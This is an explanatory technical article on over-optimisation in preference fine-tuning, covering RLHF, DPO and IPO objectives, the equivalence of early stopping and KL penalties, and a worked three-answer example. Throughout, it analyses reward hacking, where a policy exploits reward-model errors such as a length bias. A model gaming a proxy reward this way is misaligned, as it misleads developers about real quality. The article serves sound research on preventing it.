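# Weaker optimisation and early stopping as protection against over-optimisation in preference fine-tuning

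## What is being optimised, and what a weaker optimiser means

Preference fine-tuning is further training for a large language model that has already learned to predict text and to follow instructions by imitating examples. It uses judgements, made by people or other AI systems, about which of two answers to the same prompt is better. The best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), became famous with ChatGPT. A simpler form, direct preference optimisation (DPO), followed in 2023. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) places preference fine-tuning between instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. It describes the main effect as a change in style and in other qualities that are hard to quantify.

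Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, so preference fine-tuning optimises an imperfect stand-in learned from preference judgements. A developer has to decide how strongly to optimise this stand-in, and optimising it less strongly might produce a better model.

### From comparisons to a score

A single comparison consists of a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$. To turn a pile of these into something an algorithm can maximise, researchers usually assume that every answer has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of a judge preferring one answer depends on the gap between the two scores. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, makes this exact:

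$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ converts any number into a probability. A score gap of 0 means even odds, a gap of 1 means the higher-scoring answer wins 73% of the time, and a gap of 3 means it wins 95% of the time. Adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a prompt does not change these probabilities, because they depend only on the gaps.

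A reward model is a network that estimates these scores. Typically it is a copy of the language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number. Its training minimises the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

which falls as the preferred answer's score rises above the rejected one's. The loss never quite reaches zero, so a large enough network can always lower it a little further by widening gaps on pairs that it already orders correctly. According to Lambert, the most common practice is to go through the comparisons only once, to avoid overfitting. A mild form of early stopping is thus routine in RLHF before anyone has touched the language model itself.

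### The objective and its optimum

The second step of RLHF trains the language model to score well on the reward model. The field calls the language model the policy, written $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$: the probability that it gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The model from which training starts serves as the reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The standard objective is

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \text{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

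The KL divergence in the second term measures how far the policy has moved from the reference policy. It is the average of $\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over answers that the policy itself produces. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and large when the policy often gives answers that the reference policy would almost never give. The coefficient β controls how strongly this divergence is penalised. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only for answers like those it learned from, and without the penalty the policy may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

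Because text consists of discrete tokens (words or pieces of words), developers cannot differentiate this objective directly. They have long used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples answers, scores them, and raises the probability of those that did better than expected. PPO also limits each update. Once a token's probability has changed by more than a small fraction since the answer was sampled, moving it further in the same direction brings no extra gain. Best-of-n is a cruder alternative that involves no training. It draws n answers and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest, so a larger n optimises the same score more strongly.

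The objective has an exact solution, and the steps to it are short. Dividing by −β turns the maximisation into minimising the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}) - r/\beta$. Up to a constant that does not depend on the policy, this is the KL divergence between $\pi$ and the distribution

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions coincide, so the best policy is $\pi^*$ itself.

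The optimal policy is the reference policy with each answer's probability multiplied by exp(reward/β), then rescaled so the probabilities sum to 1. Suppose the reference policy gives some answer 1% of the time, and the reward model scores that answer 2 points above all the others. With β = 1 the optimal policy gives it about 7% of the time, with β = 0.5 about 36%, and with β = 0.1 practically always. If the 2 points are a mistake by the reward model, then at a low β even this small error makes the optimal policy give the overrated answer almost every time.

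DPO runs this formula backwards. Solving it for the reward gives $r = \beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta \log Z(x)$. The term with $Z$ is hopeless to compute, since it sums over every possible answer, but it is the same for both answers in a comparison, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only differences. So it cancels, and the reward model's loss becomes a loss on the policy:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(\beta\Delta)\big], \qquad \Delta = h(y_w) - h(y_l)$$

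Here $h(y)$ is the logarithm of $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the answer $y$, which is the amount by which training has raised or lowered that answer's log-probability. The margin Δ is how much more the trained policy favours the preferred answer over the rejected one than the reference policy does. It starts at zero for every pair. Each training step increases it, with a weight of $\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$ that shrinks slowly as the pair becomes better separated. At β = 0.1, the weight starts at 0.5 and drops to 0.1 only when the margin reaches about 22, by which point the odds of the preferred answer over the rejected one have grown by a factor of more than three billion. That is less extreme than it sounds when spread over several hundred tokens. DPO needs no sampling during training and no separate reward model, because $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ serves as the reward.

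### When a higher score means a worse model

Over-optimisation occurs when further training raises the proxy reward, the learned score, while true quality falls. It is easiest to see in answer length. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, against a reward model using GRPO, a variant of PPO that scores each answer relative to others for the same prompt. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark of everyday requests, the average answer grew from 737 to 1,993 tokens, while the score fell from 40.1 to 33.9.

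On a second benchmark, Arena-Hard-Auto, the same run's score rose from 66.6 to 85.8 as its answers roughly doubled in length, so the training did not simply make the model worse. Li and colleagues also trained a version whose reward shrank as answers got longer. It scored 85.9 on Arena-Hard-Auto with answers a little over half as long, and 44.1 on AlpacaEval, so the extra thousand tokens apparently did not help. However, both benchmarks use a language model as the judge, so they are proxies too, and the larger Qwen3-8B improved on both despite similar growth in length.

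*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) reported the same pattern earlier. In three settings, most of the gain in reward during RLHF came from longer answers, and a reward for length alone reproduced most of the improvement over the starting model. The paper traced the problem mainly to reward models that had learned a length bias from the comparisons. If judges choose the longer answer somewhat more often than not, longer answers become an easy way to raise the score, and training makes answers longer. The 2026 results suggest that newer reward models still have this bias.

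Lambert distinguishes over-optimisation from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples and badly on new examples of the same task. An over-optimised model gets better at the task it was set, even on new prompts, but the task was the wrong one. The distinction is harder to draw for DPO, because the policy and its implicit reward are the same object, fitted to the same pairs. Rafailov and colleagues ended the original DPO paper by asking whether a slight late dip in their results was over-optimisation. A year later, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, reported over-optimisation in DPO and two similar methods, with quality first rising and then falling as the KL divergence grows.

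Rafailov and colleagues (2024) list two usual explanations for over-optimisation in RLHF, and how well weaker optimisation or early stopping protects against it depends on which applies. One is that the reward model gives unreliable scores to answers unlike those in its training data. If so, a policy that stays close to the reference policy is fairly safe. The other is that the reward model has learned to reward the wrong thing, such as length, and does so on all answers. In that case even a short run trains some of the error into the policy, and stopping early only limits how much.

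### Ways of optimising less

Optimisation strength is how far a training procedure pushes its objective. It depends on several settings that writers do not always distinguish. Some settings change the objective itself, while others change only how far, or by what route, the policy moves towards it.

| Change | Is the policy's objective different? | What it alters |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer steps | No | Where on its path the policy stops |
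| Smaller learning rate | No | The size of each step, and so the distance covered in a fixed number of steps |
| Simpler update rule | No | The path, and possibly the solution at its end |
| Larger β | Yes | The optimum, which moves towards the reference policy |
| Underfitted reward model | Yes | The scores that the policy then learns to maximise |

The update rule is the least obvious entry. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves every parameter by its gradient times the learning rate. AdamW, a common choice for language models, rescales each parameter's step using a running record of past gradients, so that parameters with small gradients still move appreciably. DPO's loss often has many minimisers, so the choice of rule can affect which one training reaches. If there were only one, both rules would eventually reach it and the choice would affect only speed. Rafailov and colleagues'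 2024 paper gives an example with one prompt, three possible answers, and two contradictory judgements about the first two. Any policy that treats those two answers equally minimises the loss, including one that puts nearly all its probability on the third answer, which nobody judged. In real training, the loss also fails to determine a single policy, because the data are finite and the number of possible answers is astronomical.

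Researchers call this implicit regularisation, meaning that the training procedure itself favours some solutions. Explicit regularisation comes from a term in the objective, such as the KL penalty. Implicit regularisation can also come from parts of the procedure other than the number or size of steps. The examples in Lambert's chapter on the subject concern reinforcement learning on a model's own answers, which tends to keep the model closer to its starting point than imitating a fixed dataset does. In one experiment he describes, the difference is attributed entirely to where the answers come from. That is good evidence that training procedures can regularise, but we can infer little from it about whether fewer or smaller steps do so.

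β looks like the cleanest setting in the table, and in the RLHF objective it is. In DPO it is muddier, because β also multiplies the gradient and so acts partly as a step size, as Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, shows. Getting it wrong can be costly either way. *GAW-PO* (2026), which proposes a reweighted version of DPO, compares values of β by average score over 11 benchmarks. Values near 0.1 are common in practice. Standard DPO did best in a narrow range around 0.02, and at the lowest β in the comparison it lost almost all its performance.

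In DPO, how far the policy moves from the reference policy depends on the number of training steps as well as on β. In the training runs in Rafailov and colleagues' 2024 paper, the policy kept moving away from the reference policy during a single pass through the data, even though β was fixed. Lambert writes that β sets the KL divergence in DPO, which is true of the ideal optimum.

Underfitting the reward model by stopping its training early leaves that model's objective unchanged, but it changes the objective of the policy, which is later trained on the model's scores. DPO does not separate these stages, so ending a DPO run early both underfits the implicit reward and keeps the policy close to its starting point. A result about early stopping in DPO therefore does not necessarily carry over to RLHF with PPO, where a developer can stop either stage early without the other.

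### Four claims to test

The idea that weaker optimisation protects against over-optimisation bundles together four claims, each of which needs its own kind of evidence.

1. Stopping early is mathematically like adding a penalty. For each stopping time there should be some penalty strength that yields nearly the same policy. This is a matter for proof, under stated assumptions about the loss and the update rule. It could be true and of little use: a developer who had already chosen β well would gain nothing by stopping.

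2. True quality peaks before training ends. Showing this requires a measure of quality independent of the proxy, which some experimenters supply by letting a separate scoring model stand in for the truth (the gold reward).

3. A weaker optimiser reaches a better solution, and not merely an earlier point on the same path. A fair test compares policies at equal KL divergence or equal proxy reward. If a gentle run after 10,000 steps matches an aggressive run after 2,000 in both distance and quality, the gentle optimiser was only slower.

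4. Developers can recognise the right stopping point in practice. Outside the laboratory there is no gold reward to consult, only signals such as the loss, the KL divergence, answer length and a limited number of fresh judgements. A peak that becomes visible only after the fact protects nobody, unless someone saved a checkpoint (a copy of the model) near it and can tell which one it was.

These can fail separately. If quality peaks early but gentle and aggressive optimisers follow the same curve of quality against distance, the choice of optimiser hardly matters and the result depends on the stopping rule. If a gentler update rule produces better policies at the same distance, even stopping the aggressive run at the best point will not make up the difference.

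## The argument that stopping early equals adding a penalty

The idea that stopping early works like a penalty is much older than language models. In the 1970s, applied mathematicians were stopping iterative solvers early on problems where small errors in the data cause large errors in the solution. By 1989, neural network researchers were doing the same with gradient descent. Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018) trace this history in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* and prove some of the sharpest results for the simplest case, a linear model fitted by least squares. The argument carries over to the different problem of training a policy to maximise a reward, and it becomes exact in one idealised setting.

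### Least squares

A linear model predicts a number as a weighted sum of features, and least squares chooses the weights that minimise the average squared error on the training data. Let $X$ be the table of features for $n$ examples. If we use the eigenvectors of $X^\top X/n$ as axes, the problem splits into separate one-dimensional problems. Each eigenvector's eigenvalue λ measures how much the features vary along that direction. Let $\hat w$ be the least-squares weight in one direction.

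Gradient descent starts from zero, and each step of size η closes a fraction ηλ of the remaining distance to $\hat w$. After $T$ steps a fraction $(1-\eta\lambda)^T$ of the distance is left, so the weight is

$$w_T = \big[1-(1-\eta\lambda)^T\big]\,\hat w$$

Ridge regression runs to the end but adds a penalty of $c$ times the squared length of the weight vector. Its solution in the same direction is

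$$w_{\text{ridge}} = \frac{\lambda}{\lambda+c}\,\hat w$$

Both procedures shrink the least-squares weights towards zero, and both shrink them most where λ is small. When λ is very small the first factor is about $\eta\lambda T$ and the second about $\lambda/c$, so the two agree if $c = 1/(\eta T)$. With η = 0.1 and 100 steps, the matching penalty is $c$ = 0.1:

| λ | Fraction of $\hat w$ kept by stopping | Fraction kept by ridge |
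|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 0.095 | 0.091 |
| 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.010 |

The shrinkage helps because of noise. Where the features hardly vary, the data contain little information about the weight, and $\hat w$ is mostly noise. For very small steps, with $t=\eta T$, a true weight $w_0$ and noise of variance σ², Ali and colleagues' formula for the expected squared error in one direction is

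$$w_0^2\,e^{-2\lambda t} + \frac{\sigma^2}{n\lambda}\big(1-e^{-\lambda t}\big)^2$$

The first term is the part of the true weight that the model has not yet learned, and it falls with time. The second is the noise that the model has fitted, and it rises. Their sum falls until $t = \frac{1}{\lambda}\log(1+n\lambda w_0^2/\sigma^2)$ and then rises. Each direction therefore has its own best stopping time, so a single stopping time for the whole run is a compromise between them.

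Ali and colleagues prove that, for very small steps, the stopped model's expected squared error is at most 1.69 times that of ridge with $c=1/t$, whatever the features and whenever training stops. If the true weights have no preferred direction and both methods use their best settings, the ratio lies between 1 and 1.22. In a simulation with 500 examples and 1,000 features, the ratio was 1.0036.

The lower limit of 1 means that in this setting well-timed stopping never beats a well-chosen ridge penalty. This is because ridge with the right $c$ is the Bayes estimator when the weights and noise are normally distributed, and no other estimator has a lower average error. Stopping can do better than ridge if the true weights are larger in the directions where features vary most. Each stopped model is the exact solution of a penalised problem, with a penalty slightly different from ridge's. The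 penalty's strength in a given direction is $\lambda/\big((1-\eta\lambda)^{-T}-1\big)$, which is close to $1/(\eta T)$ for small λ and falls quickly as λ grows. Ali and colleagues show that every stopping time is optimal for some distribution of true weights.

However, these results concern overfitting to random noise, not a reward model that is consistently wrong about certain answers. To see what early stopping does with such a reward model, we need to consider a policy that maximises a score.

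### The same argument for a policy

When a single prompt has a finite list of possible answers, each answer $y$ can have its own adjustable logit $\theta_y$, so that $\pi(y)$ is proportional to $e^{\theta_y}$. Ordinary gradient ascent measures step size by how far the logits move, while natural policy gradient uses the KL divergence between the old and new probabilities. It does this by multiplying the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, which describes how sensitive the probabilities are to each logit.

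For this table of logits the result is simple. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) includes a proof that the natural gradient step raises each logit by η times the answer's advantage, which here is its reward minus the policy's average reward. The average is the same for every answer, so it disappears when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \;\propto\; \pi_t(y)\, e^{\eta\, r(y)}$$

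Starting from the reference policy, $T$ steps multiply each answer's probability by the same factor $T$ times over:

$$\pi_T(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{\eta T\, r(y)}$$

The optimum of the KL-penalised objective is $\pi^*(y)\propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$. The two are identical when

$$\beta = \frac{1}{\eta T}$$

Unlike the match with ridge, this one is exact, and it holds for any step size. If the step size changes during training, the sum of the step sizes replaces ηT.

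*Elementary Analysis of Policy Gradient Methods* (2024) presents each natural gradient step as maximising the reward minus 1/η times the KL divergence from the current policy. A run of $T$ steps solves $T$ of these penalised problems, each starting from the last solution. The penalty for moving away from the current policy stays strong throughout, but the policy moves further from the reference policy at every step.

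In practice RLHF usually combines a penalty with a finite number of steps. Cen, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Fast Global Convergence of Natural Policy Gradient Methods with Entropy Regularization*, write out the update for a penalised objective with a uniform reference policy. The same algebra works for any reference policy, and shows that a run with coefficient β, stopped after $T$ steps, is at the optimum for a larger coefficient:

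$$\beta_{\text{effective}} = \frac{\beta}{1-(1-\eta\beta)^T}$$

The denominator is the same shrinkage factor as in least squares. With β = 0.1 and η = 0.1, the policy after 25 steps is the optimum for a penalty coefficient of 0.45, and after 500 steps it has almost reached the optimum for 0.1. Stopping early can therefore only make the effective penalty stronger than the developer chose, which helps if β was too low but hurts if it was already high enough.

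### An example with three answers

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers. The reference policy gives an ordinary answer 80% of the time, a good one 19% of the time and an exploitative one 1% of the time. The reward model scores them 0, 1 and 2. Their true rewards are 0, 1 and 0, so the reward model is right about the first two and badly wrong about the third. Natural policy gradient moves the policy as follows:

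| ηT | Matching β | Ordinary | Good | Exploitative | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ∞ | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.20 | 0.91 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 1.37 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.73 | 1.71 | 0.25 |

The proxy reward rises throughout, while the true reward peaks and then falls, which is the pattern of over-optimisation. At first, most of the probability lost by the ordinary answer goes to the good one, because the good answer starts out 19 times as likely as the exploitative one. But each unit of ηT multiplies the odds of the exploitative answer against the good one by $e$, about 2.7, so the two are equally likely after about three units.

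The average true reward peaks at 0.515 when ηT = ½ log 80, or about 2.19, which corresponds to a β of about 0.46. At that point the policy's average proxy reward is exactly 1, the same as the good answer's score. Beyond it, the reward model's mistake makes the good answer look worse than average, so training starts to make it less likely.

### Why the update rule matters as well

Plain gradient ascent gives quite a different outcome in the same example. According to *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, it changes each answer's logit by η times the answer's advantage times the answer's current probability. The probability factor, which the natural gradient lacks, slows changes to the logits of rare answers.

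At the start, the average proxy reward is 0.21. Under the plain gradient, the good answer's logit grows at a rate of 0.19 × 0.79 = 0.150 and the exploitative answer's at 0.01 × 1.79 = 0.018, so the log-ratio of the good answer to the exploitative one changes at +0.13 per unit of ηT. Under the natural gradient, it changes at −1, which is the good answer's score minus the exploitative answer's. The plain gradient therefore begins by favouring the good answer over the exploitative one, while the natural gradient begins by favouring the exploitative answer, although both maximise the same reward from the same starting point.

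In a numerical run of the plain gradient, the true reward rises to about 0.99 and starts to fall only after ηT has passed 100. Speed alone doesn't explain the difference from the natural gradient, because both runs peak at the same average proxy reward of 1, where the true reward is 0.99 under the plain gradient and 0.515 under the natural one. The gap is similar at equal KL divergence from the reference policy. The plain gradient peaks at a divergence of about 1.6, where the natural gradient's true reward is about 0.48. No stopping time for the natural gradient, and no choice of β in the exact penalised problem, would give the result that the plain gradient reaches.

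This example is the kind of evidence needed to show that a weaker optimiser can find a better solution, although it is only a toy problem. The KL-penalised optimum has the highest proxy reward of any policy at its distance from the reference policy. Natural gradient follows these optima throughout training, so it gains as much proxy reward as possible for a given distance, including by exploiting the reward model's mistakes. The plain gradient gains less proxy reward for the same distance, and in this example that inefficiency happens to lead to a better solution.

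The plain gradient is slow to raise the probability of rare answers whether they are bad or good, so this is not a general argument for using it. Suppose the reward model is right and the third answer is worth 2. By ηT = 4, a policy trained with the natural gradient gives that answer 73% of the time, and one trained with the plain gradient gives it 1.4% of the time. The plain-gradient policy then stays near the second-best answer for a long time. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) reports a simulation in which plain policy gradient, given a bad starting point, spent about 8 million iterations near a suboptimal solution. Adding an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for spreading its probability, made convergence much faster.

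The delay can be far worse when a problem involves several choices in sequence. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes problems in which the plain gradient takes more than exponentially long to come within 0.15 of the best achievable value, again because the best action's probability is too close to zero. So the plain gradient protects against the reward model's errors about rare answers, but it also fails to learn what the reward model gets right about them. Which effect matters more depends on whether the reward model is mostly wrong about the rare answers it scores highly.

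### More than one step of choice

A language model makes one choice per token, so a full answer is a sequence of decisions. Such problems are usually modelled as a Markov decision process, in which the policy picks an action in each state, receives a reward and moves to a new state. For text, the state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far. The multiplication argument no longer works directly, because the value of a token depends on how the policy will continue, which changes during training.

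Müller and Cayci (2024), in *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, prove that the equivalence survives if the steps are infinitesimally small. At time $t$, natural policy gradient has reached exactly

$$\pi_t = \arg\max_{\pi}\Big\{R(\pi) - \frac{1}{t}\sum_s d^{\pi}(s)\,\text{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid s)\big)\Big\}$$

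where $R$ is the total reward, with later rewards discounted, and $d^{\pi}(s)$ is how often the policy visits state $s$. The penalty is the KL divergence in each state, weighted by how much time the trained policy spends there.

The proof describes a policy by how often each combination of state and action occurs. The total reward is linear in these frequencies because it is the sum of each combination's frequency times its reward. The gradient of a linear function is the same everywhere, so by time $t$ the accumulated gradient is $t$ times the reward. At the penalised optimum, the gradient of the penalty has to balance the reward, and the two conditions coincide when the penalty has strength $1/t$. The single-prompt result follows from the same reasoning.

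For steps of finite size, Müller and Cayci prove a weaker result. They give upper and lower bounds on how fast the policy approaches the best achievable reward, with an error that shrinks exponentially in the number of steps. The rate depends on how much worse the best suboptimal action is than the optimal one. They do not show that every intermediate policy solves a penalised problem.

The theorem also covers training that is never stopped. When several policies tie for the highest reward, natural gradient converges to the one closest to the starting policy in the weighted KL divergence above. This is implicit regularisation in the strict sense. Earlier work on related methods had either bounded the distance to such a solution without identifying the limit, or relied on an explicit penalty that faded during training.

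This preference does little to prevent over-optimisation, because it only breaks ties. If the reward model scores two answers equally, training leaves their relative odds as they were in the reference policy. But if it scores an exploitative answer even slightly higher than the good one, the exploitative answer eventually becomes the more likely of the two, so any protection has to come from stopping before then.

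### Neural networks, PPO and AdamW

The exact results assume that every action in every state has its own parameter and that the algorithm uses the exact gradient, and neither assumption holds for a language model.

A network's parameters affect many answers at once. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* shows that the natural gradient update is then the parameter change whose effect on the log-probabilities best fits the advantages by least squares. If the fit is perfect, something like the multiplication rule still holds. Otherwise, raising the probability of one answer also changes the probability of others that the network represents similarly. The fit also changes as the network learns, so the steps no longer add up to $\eta T r(y)$.

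There is also much less theory about the plain gradient method for policies that are not tables of logits. With one parameter per action, *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* proves that the plain gradient method eventually finds the best policy if the steps are small and training covers every state. *Ordering-based Conditions for Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) describes the corresponding question as unsolved for policies built on a fixed set of features, even when those features can represent the rewards perfectly.

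Cen and colleagues note that PPO can be viewed as a generalisation of natural gradient. But PPO never computes the Fisher matrix, and it learns only from answers it has sampled. With eight samples per prompt, an answer that the policy gives 1% of the time is missing from all eight about 92% of the time. In this respect PPO resembles the plain gradient. This may provide little protection, though, because many exploits, such as extra length, are features that many answers share to some degree, so they are not rare like the third answer in the example.

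On its first step, AdamW rescales the update so that every parameter moves by nearly the same amount, whatever the size of its gradient. In the three-answer example, the logits of the good and the exploitative answer would both rise by η, leaving their log-ratio unchanged. This zero change lies between the plain gradient's +0.13 and the natural gradient's −1. The corresponding figure is harder to determine in a network with shared parameters, and no theorem establishes which penalty, if any, a stopped AdamW run corresponds to.

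The policy argument applies less closely to DPO than to PPO, because DPO fits a loss to a fixed set of comparisons. In that respect DPO is closer to least squares, but its loss is logistic, and Ali and colleagues leave the logistic case to future work.

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, offer a direct test of how far the idealised algebra holds for language models. They study reference resets, which means periodically making the current policy the new reference policy. By the multiplication argument, if each of $k$ rounds reaches its optimum with coefficient β, the final policy is the one a single run with coefficient β/$k$ would reach.

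Two runs used GRPO and the Adam optimiser to train Pythia 1B, a small open model, to summarise Reddit posts. A larger reward model supplied the gold reward. One run had β = 0.3 and a reset every 200 steps, and the other had β = 0.06 and no resets. After 1,200 steps the two had roughly the same proxy reward, as the algebra predicts, but the gold reward was much higher in the run with resets.

In a wider comparison, the gold reward model scored the summaries of the model trained with resets above the reference summaries 78.1% of the time, against 62.2% for standard GRPO with a tuned β. Resets improved two of the other three models, by 8 and 16 percentage points, and made the fourth, Qwen 2.5 1.5B, half a point worse. For Pythia 1B, no fixed β matched the resets. Lowering β from round to round, to keep the theoretical optimum the same as with resets, closed only part of the gap.

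Ackermann and colleagues think that long training within each round moves the policy towards flat regions, where small changes to the parameters hardly affect the reward, and that the reward model is more accurate there. They found that the gradient's size and the reward model's error fell together late in each round, but their proof of the link assumes continuous actions, whereas text consists of discrete tokens. Whether or not this explanation is right, two procedures with the same theoretical optimum produced models of clearly different quality. The result is not straightforward support for stopping early, because they found it important to keep training after the proxy reward had levelled off.

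### When to stop, and what stopping adds

In the idealised setting, stopping early is a form of regularisation because it yields the same policy as an explicit KL penalty. Lambert says that most RLHF systems use this penalty, and that many alternatives have appeared in the literature but were dropped from the next model in the same line of work. In experiments, too, a KL penalty has acted much like early stopping. But if the two are the same, stopping cannot improve on a well-chosen penalty. In the three-answer example, setting β to 0.46 and training to convergence gives the same policy as stopping at ηT = 2.19.

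In practice, stopping early takes less compute than tuning a penalty. A single run without a penalty passes through the optimum for every β from infinity downwards, so its saved checkpoints amount to a full search over penalty strengths. With a penalty, each value of β needs its own run. The saving holds only to the extent that actual training follows the idealised path.

The equivalence also does not determine when to stop, because that depends on the true reward, which the algorithm does not use. If only the true rewards in the example change, to 0, 1 and 2, they match the reward model, and the true reward rises for as long as training continues, so stopping at any point gives up some true reward. If they are instead 1, 0 and 0, the first step makes the policy worse. The probabilities, proxy reward and KL divergence follow the same course in both cases as in the original example, so they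 cannot be used to tell the three apart. Doubling the reward model's scores also halves the best ηT, so a stopping time that works for one reward model may not suit another.

In least squares, the best time to stop also depends on unknown quantities (the true weights and the amount of noise), but a developer can estimate it by measuring the error on held-out examples, which contain the real target. In preference fine-tuning, scoring held-out prompts with the same reward model can't replace this check, because the reward model makes the same mistakes on them.

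## The argument from scarce preference data

The three-answer example assumed a mistake in the reward model. In practice, such mistakes can come from a shortage of data. Preference datasets often hold only one judgement for each pair of answers, which makes it look as if one answer always wins. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2023) showed in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that fitting such data exactly removes the effect of the KL penalty, whatever the value of β.

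### How the penalty loses its force

Suppose $y_1$ beats $y_2$ in every comparison. Widening the gap between their rewards then always improves the Bradley-Terry fit, so the best-fitting gap is infinite. The optimal policy depends on this gap divided by β, which is still infinite however large β is. The optimal policy therefore never produces $y_2$, even if the reference policy produced it half the time.

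People's preferences are rarely so one-sided, but small samples of them often are. Azar and colleagues give the example of an answer that judges prefer 80% of the time. Three judgements will be unanimous 52% of the time, and ten will be unanimous 11% of the time.

In DPO the implied reward gap is βΔ, so for a pair like this the margin Δ has no finite optimum. β still affects how fast the margin grows. If each answer has its own logit, small plain gradient steps widen the margin at a rate of $2\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$ per unit of ηT, the step size times the number of steps. Integrating gives

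$$\beta\Delta + e^{\beta\Delta} - 1 = 2\beta^2\,\eta T$$

| ηT | Margin with β = 0.1 | Margin with β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.79 |
| 100 | 7.9 | 5.3 |
| 10,000 | 53 | 9.9 |

A larger β makes the margin grow faster at first, because it multiplies the gradient, but more slowly later. In the long run, every tenfold increase in training adds about 2.3/β to the margin. So β restrains a run of fixed length, and the claim that the penalty has no force strictly applies only to training that never stops. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) likewise notes that β can slow the approach to the degenerate solution, but training still ends up there.

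Azar and colleagues demonstrated the effect with three answers and one comparison per pair, where the comparisons formed a consistent ranking. They ran 18,000 steps with the Adam optimiser, and at every β they tried, DPO converged on always giving the top answer. Adam keeps taking sizeable steps as the gradient shrinks, so these runs probably got much closer to the limit than plain gradient descent would have.

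Fisch and colleagues prove that, when each answer appears in only one pair, DPO's loss approaches its minimum as long as the rejected answers' probabilities go to zero and the preferred answers' probabilities shrink more slowly or not at all. A policy that almost never gives any of the preferred answers can therefore fit the data almost perfectly. If each answer had its own logit, gradient descent would not find such a policy, because each step would raise the preferred answer's logit, lower the rejected answer's by the same amount, and leave the logits of unseen answers unchanged. This is not guaranteed for a network whose parameters affect many answers at once.

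### The buffer in RLHF

RLHF fits the same comparisons, but Azar and colleagues suggest that it often avoids this problem because the reward model underfits in practice. Developers regularise the reward model and usually train it on the comparisons only once, so the reward gaps stay finite and β still has an effect. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this protection. They offer this explanation as an observation about practice and do not test it experimentally.

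Underfitting the reward model may protect against over-optimisation less than it seems to. At a low β, even a 2-point error can dominate the policy, so an underfit reward model can still produce reward gaps that are far too large.

The protection that underfitting provides is not really exclusive to RLHF, since DPO's implicit reward will also underfit if training ends soon enough. Early stopping is therefore an obvious fix for DPO. Azar and colleagues mention it in half a sentence, as an additional form of regularisation that can curb this kind of overfitting. They do not analyse how well it works or when to stop, and change the objective instead.

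### A finite target for the margin

Azar and colleagues trace the problem to the scale on which RLHF and DPO measure success. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, both methods maximise the average log-odds of beating a comparison answer, minus a KL penalty. On that scale, raising a win rate from 98% to 99% counts about as much as raising it from 50% to 67%, and reaching 100% counts as an infinite gain. Their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), uses the win rate itself. Each answer's reward then lies between 0 and 1, so the rewards of two answers differ by at most 1 and the KL penalty is always weighed against a finite gain.

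As with DPO, the policy can learn directly from the comparisons. The IPO loss for one comparison is, up to a constant factor,

$$\Big(\Delta - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

The loss is lowest when the margin is 1/(2β), which is 5 for β = 0.1 and 0.5 for β = 1. Beyond that point the loss rises, so training pushes the margin back. DPO's loss, by contrast, always falls as the margin widens, if only slightly.

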